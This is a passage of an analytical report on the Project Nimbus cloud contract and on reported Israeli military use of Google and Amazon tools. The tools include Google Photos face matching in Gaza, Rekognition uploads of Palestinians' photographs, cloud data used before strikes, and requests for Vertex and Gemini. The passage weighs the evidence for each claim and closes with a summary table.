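The fullest account of the contract came in October 2025 from +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, based on leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a finalized version of the contract. According to their investigation, republished by the Indian news site The Wire, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if Israel breaches their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. If they do, they face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, the only limits are that Israel's use must not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or involve reselling the technology. These terms closely match what Google's staff had expected in January 2021, and both sets of documents are more credible because they agree despite coming from opposite sides of the deal.

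A second clause in the leaked contract applies when a foreign court orders Google to hand over Israel's data and forbids it to tell Israel. Google must then send Israel a payment within 24 hours, in an amount that reveals the country's telephone code. For an order from the United States, whose code is 1, Google pays 1,000 shekels, and for one from Italy, code 39, it pays 3,900. If the gag order prohibits even this signal, Google must pay 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with American law.

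Google called it "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations. It also told the technology site Android Authority that a request for proposals, which sets out what a customer wants from bidders, "does not reflect a final contract." That reply is weaker because the reporters also cite the finalized contract, and Google declined to tell them which demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality obligations. Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever sent such a payment. The Finance Ministry said it was baseless to suggest that Israel makes companies break the law, but it also said that "stringent contractual obligations" bind both companies to protect Israel's vital interests.

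Israel had a serious reason for wanting terms like these. A state that moves its tax, health and welfare systems onto foreign companies' platforms needs to know that they will keep running, above all in a war. Officials worried that a foreign court might order a shutdown, or that a company under pressure from employees or shareholders might "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and cut off service. Koren's campaign tried to apply this kind of pressure. In the government's view, a company in California should not decide which branches of an elected government may use its services. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* defends the contract as the kind a state makes as a preferred customer, with most of the data kept in Israel and disputes settled by arbitration.

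Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military gave the state less protection. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew access to some of its products from Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, after the same reporters revealed that the unit had stored a vast collection of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. According to Globes, Microsoft could do this easily because the calls were on servers outside Israel under a standard commercial contract. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the collection to Amazon.

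For Israel, this episode showed why the Nimbus terms were necessary. But it also weakens the argument from continuity, because Microsoft withdrew particular services from one unit without shutting down the Israeli state. A contract could guarantee that hospitals and tax offices stay online while letting the supplier suspend a surveillance program. The leaked terms protect both equally, which isn't necessary to keep the welfare system running.

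Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed what the unit was doing, so a right to suspend service is of little use to a supplier that doesn't know about the abuse. Google appears to have no such right and to see little of what the military does on Nimbus. If a newspaper revealed an abuse that Israeli law allowed, Google could stop it only by breaking the contract and paying the penalties. Google may also find it hard to leave later because, according to its second internal report, Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years.

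## What the Israeli military is reported to have done with the tools

Since Koren resigned, journalists have reported military use of both companies' products, but they have learned much more about Amazon than about Google. The reported case closest to her prediction involves Amazon's Rekognition. Leaked documents show that the military asked for Google's AI tools and used some of them, but don't show what it used them for. Israeli intelligence officers also used a Google product that wasn't part of Nimbus to recognize faces in Gaza.

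### Google Photos in Gaza

In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Israeli military intelligence, including Unit 8200, was running a face recognition program in Gaza. The sources were anonymous Israeli officials, three of whom said they had come forward because they considered the program a misuse of time and resources, according to The Jerusalem Post. The army first used the program to look for the hostages Hamas had taken on October 7, 2023, and then increasingly to find people with ties to Hamas. Soldiers set up checkpoints with cameras along the roads Palestinians were using to flee the fighting. A United Nations report from November 2023, which the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point quotes, supports the account of the checkpoints, describing displaced people having to show their IDs and undergo "what appears to be a facial recognition scan."

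The program combined software from Corsight, an Israeli company, with Google Photos, Google's consumer service for storing and sorting pictures. Google Photos groups pictures that seem to show the same face and lets the user name each group. The officers uploaded a database of people they already knew, then searched other pictures for the same faces. PetaPixel's *Israel’s Vast Facial Recognition Program in Gaza Exposed* (2024) quotes a passage in which an officer said that Corsight's software struggled with grainy footage and obscured faces, and wrongly linked some people to Hamas. An Israeli official said that Google Photos worked better than the alternatives.

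Google spokesperson Joshua Cruz said that Photos is free, widely available and "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs." That is accurate, but the army supplied the identities itself. The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024) reports that Cruz declined to explain how the army's program was consistent with the product's rule against causing "serious and immediate harm."

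The episode is weak evidence about Nimbus. Anyone with a Google account can use Photos, and the military would still have had access to it if Google had canceled the Nimbus contract. No Tech for Apartheid said the episode showed that the military "will use any technology made available to them" unless Google acts to prevent harm. That is a reasonable worry about the customer. Koren told The Intercept that Google's public AI principles had no influence on Google Cloud's business decisions. The military's use of Photos can't show that, because Google Cloud didn't sell it.

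The best-known arrest in the Times report was that of the poet Mosab Abu Toha. Soldiers stopped him in November 2023 as he tried to leave Gaza for Egypt with his family, and they called out his full legal name before he had spoken. He said they beat and interrogated him over two days, and the army later told him it had been a mistake. The soldiers had the right name, so the face recognition had apparently worked. The mistake was more likely in the list of wanted people that a program then matched him to, in which case more accurate face recognition would not have prevented it. The reporting doesn't establish whether Corsight's software or Google Photos recognized him.

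### Millions of photographs on Amazon's cloud

On November 16, 2026, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in The Guardian, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center near Tel Aviv. An army department called Rolling Stone notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024 and wanted to use Rekognition for a face recognition project, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The department runs a system of the same name with records on millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The records include identity-card photographs, relatives, work permits and checkpoint crossings, according to a Russian-language summary, NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026).

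Both NEWSru.co.il and Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* describe the army's wider transfer of intelligence data to Amazon as part of Nimbus, so the photographs probably moved under the contract too. If so, the army was using a Nimbus supplier's AI on Palestinians' faces, which is very close to what Koren feared. But the supplier was Amazon, which fits ID Tech Wire's 2022 report that biometric support would probably not come from Google.

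The Guardian could not establish whether the 3.5 million pictures included those that soldiers took at checkpoints in Gaza. It is also unclear whether the system ever became operational, according to BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, which summarizes a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, answered that it has no "visibility" into the workloads its customers run and doesn't discuss customers without their consent. The army said it doesn't comment on contracts or services related to operational needs. AWS rejected an allegation that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, calling any suggestion of more than routine customer visits "wrong and unsubstantiated." Neither AWS nor the army is reported to have denied the upload.

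AWS may well be telling the truth about the pictures, but if Rolling Stone notified Amazon that it was uploading them to use Rekognition, the company knew who the customer was, which product it wanted and roughly why, without opening any of the images. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after a similar exposure in 2025, whereas Amazon's reported answer included no promise of a review.

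### From a score to a suspect

Two days later HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor, published a critique of the story titled *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*. In it, Truzman (2026) objected that The Guardian had never told readers that Rekognition produces a similarity score, not a match.

Rekognition compares two faces and scores their similarity on a scale up to 100. A score of 99 doesn't mean there is a 99 percent chance that the two pictures show the same person. Stored faces that score above the customer's threshold are candidates, and someone still has to decide whether any of them is the right person. For public-safety uses, Amazon recommends a threshold of at least 99 and tells customers to have people review the results before acting on them.

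Suppose, for illustration, that the 3.5 million photographs all show different people and that the false-match rate is one in 100,000, as in the earlier example of two million faces. One search then returns about 35 wrong candidates, plus the right person if they are in the collection and the software finds them. A stricter threshold might cut the false-match rate to one in ten million, or about one wrong candidate for every three searches, but the software would then miss more of the people it was supposed to find.

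At the original error rate, comparing a passerby with a list of 1,000 wanted people would return a wrong match only once in a hundred searches. Nobody has reported which kind of search the army ran or Rekognition's error rate on these pictures, so the illustration can't show how many Palestinians, if any, were wrongly flagged.

Truzman's point about scores is therefore correct but not very reassuring. With millions of stored faces, the software's output is dangerous unless someone checks it, and Amazon's advice to check it doesn't show that the army did. Truzman rightly asks whether officers treated the results as leads or as grounds for detention. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, notes the same gap and adds that the documents don't tie Rekognition to any particular arrest.

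Two of the objections limit what the story can prove. The Guardian cited the New York Times' finding that face recognition in Gaza had wrongly flagged civilians, but that program used Corsight and Google Photos, so its mistakes are not evidence about Rekognition. Truzman also points out that The Guardian named Rekognition only in connection with identifying hostages. When describing the identification of suspected terrorists, it referred to "facial recognition technology" in general. The Jerusalem Post attributes both uses to Rekognition, which seems to go further than The Guardian's report.

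Davies and Abraham both worked on *NAZA*, a Guardian-produced documentary about the surveillance and killing of Palestinians, and the newspaper disclosed this only in a note at the end of the article. The complaint is fair because readers have to rely on the reporters' descriptions of the documents, which the article didn't reproduce, as ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) noted. But the reporters' work on the film doesn't make the documents false, and Truzman doesn't argue that they are.

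He also observes that Rolling Stone was moving data to Amazon throughout 2023, starting months before the October 7 attacks. The war therefore can't explain why the transfer began, which helps Koren's case because she had warned in 2021 about routine surveillance of Palestinians.

### Storage, analysis and air strikes

Koren didn't predict that Nimbus would help choose targets, but other critics raised the possibility. A server that stores a recorded phone call, a program that transcribes it and an officer who decides to bomb the caller's house do very different jobs. There is good evidence that outside companies helped with storage, weaker evidence that they helped with analysis and no evidence that they helped choose targets.

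Col. Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the unit that processes data for the whole Israeli military, gave the only detailed public account by a serving officer. On July 10, 2024, she told a conference near Tel Aviv that the army was using cloud storage and AI from civilian companies in the Gaza war. +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained a recording of her talk for an investigation, which Responsible Statecraft reposted as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

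Dembinsky said that the army already had an internal cloud, which she called a "weapons platform." It ran programs for marking bombing targets and watching live drone footage. When the ground invasion began in late October 2023, so many new users joined that the system overloaded, and the army's spare servers weren't enough. The army then turned to outside companies, and she said their most important advantage was their AI. She credited them with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Her slides showed the logos of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but she didn't say what each had supplied. The army told the reporters that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from the internal cloud to the companies' clouds.

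The investigation has more detail on Amazon, but most of it comes from anonymous sources. Three of them said the Military Intelligence Directorate kept a data system on AWS that held surveillance information on almost everyone in Gaza. The army had used it since at least the end of 2022. One intelligence source described working with two screens, one connected to the army's own systems and the other to Amazon's cloud.

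Defense sources called this material "negligible" in operational terms compared with what the army kept on its own servers. But three people who had taken part in attacks said that in some cases it had provided "supplementary information" before air strikes on suspected militants, some of which killed many civilians. In another case, an officer used it to learn who was inside a building where a senior Hamas member was hiding among hundreds of refugees and sick people. The army called off a strike on the building because it couldn't tell where inside he was and feared damage to Israel's image.

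If these accounts are accurate, Amazon's cloud helped officers carry out strikes on targets they had already found by other means. The reporters could not confirm that the army had bought the system under Nimbus. A defense source said most new cloud contracts since the war began had gone through Nimbus, but this system was older than the war. According to Data Center Dynamics, Amazon answered with a general statement about making its technology available to "all our customers, wherever they are located."

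Storage can still matter a great deal to targeting. Col. Avi Dadon, who ran the Defense Ministry's purchasing until 2023, told the reporters that finding a person to "eliminate" requires "billions of details" that seem uninteresting when the army collects them. He said the army would have to keep deleting such details if it stored them on its own servers, whereas a public cloud has room for all of them. He was describing what the cloud makes possible, not a particular strike.

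The army's assurance about attack systems does not rule out their using outside AI. Col. Assaf Navot, a former senior army technology official who now works for a company that helps military units move to the cloud, said the challenge was to bring the "brain" of the cloud companies into the army's closed networks. An attack system could then stay on military servers and still use a commercial model. The reporters' example was a Microsoft service, not one from Google or Amazon. They could not confirm that any cloud company had helped develop Lavender, an army program that, by their account, listed suspected militants for assassination.

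The Intercept (2025) reported that Amazon had also sold cloud services to Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, the two state-owned arms makers that must buy such services through Nimbus. Amazon declined to say whether it had assessed the effect of these sales on human rights.

### The army's requests to Google

The best evidence about Google comes from internal documents that the Washington Post reported on in January 2025. Soon after the war began, an employee in Google's cloud division escalated requests from Israel's Defense Ministry for more access to the company's AI, according to Middle East Eye's *Google facilitated AI tools for Israeli military during war on Gaza*. The ministry urgently wanted to expand its use of Vertex, a Google platform that applies AI to a customer's own data. An employee warned that the military might otherwise turn to Amazon.

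Employees asked for further access on the military's behalf in the spring and summer of 2024. Documents from as late as November 2024 indicate that the military was using Google's AI tools. They also include a request for Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Google, Amazon and the military declined to comment on the Post's report.

Vertex matters to Koren's argument because Google had made AutoML part of it in 2021. The ministry was asking to expand its use of a platform that could train models on its own data, as critics of the training documents had feared. But the documents don't show what data it used or what it wanted a model to find. Middle East Eye doesn't identify the contract behind the requests either. Nimbus is the most likely, since the ministry already had its own entry point to Google's cloud and a Nimbus discount. The requests are consistent with Google's denial, which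 doesn't rule out unclassified military work.

The warning about Amazon complicates Koren's demand that Google withdraw. If Google alone had refused, the ministry could have turned to Amazon, the other Nimbus supplier. That is a reason to press both companies, as the workers' 2021 letter did, but it also suggests that Google's withdrawal would have hindered the army less than the campaign implied.

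In February 2026 the Post reported a more specific allegation, which a former Google employee had made in a confidential complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. The allegation concerned a support request that Google's cloud division received in July 2024 from an Israeli military email address. According to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the sender wanted Gemini to identify objects such as drones, armored vehicles and soldiers more reliably. The Jerusalem Post says Gemini was to analyze drone footage. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint calls a military contractor.

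The complaint alleges that Google's staff gave technical guidance and ran internal tests to improve the results, according to IBTimes UK. Google disputes this, saying the account spent very little on AI and received only standard help-desk guidance, according to a summary in AllMind AI's *Google accused of aiding IDF aerial footage analysis*. Low spending would suggest a trial rather than large-scale analysis of drone footage. But even in a trial, a model that finds soldiers from the air has an obvious military use. The complaint links the work to operations in Gaza without concrete evidence, and it is unclear whether the account was connected to Nimbus.

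The former employee argued that this help broke the AI Principles, which in 2024 still included the pledges on weapons and surveillance. According to The Intercept, Google had told the news site Defense One in 2022 that the Principles covered only "custom AI work," so the military could use its technology "fairly broadly." Under that interpretation, Google could have given standard advice about Gemini. If its engineers ran tests on a military customer's problem, as the complaint alleges, that was much closer to custom work.

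| Claim | Best evidence | Provider | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officers used Google Photos to recognize faces in Gaza | Anonymous officials (New York Times) | Google, outside Nimbus | Whether it led to any wrongful arrest |
| The army uploaded 3.5 million photographs for use with Rekognition | Leaked documents and military sources (The Guardian) | Amazon, probably under Nimbus | Whether the system became operational, and who checked the results |
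| Officers consulted surveillance data on a commercial cloud before air strikes | Anonymous sources (+972 and Local Call) | Amazon | Whether the army bought the system under Nimbus |
| Commercial cloud and AI services helped the army in Gaza | Recorded talk by Col. Dembinsky | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Which company supplied what |
| The military sought more access to Vertex and asked for Gemini | Leaked Google documents (Washington Post) | Google, probably under Nimbus | What the military used the tools for |
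| Google's staff helped a military contractor analyze drone footage | Whistleblower complaint, which Google disputes | Google, contract unknown | How much help they gave, and whether the army used the results |
| A Nimbus tool chose targets for air strikes | None | None identified | Whether it happened at all |
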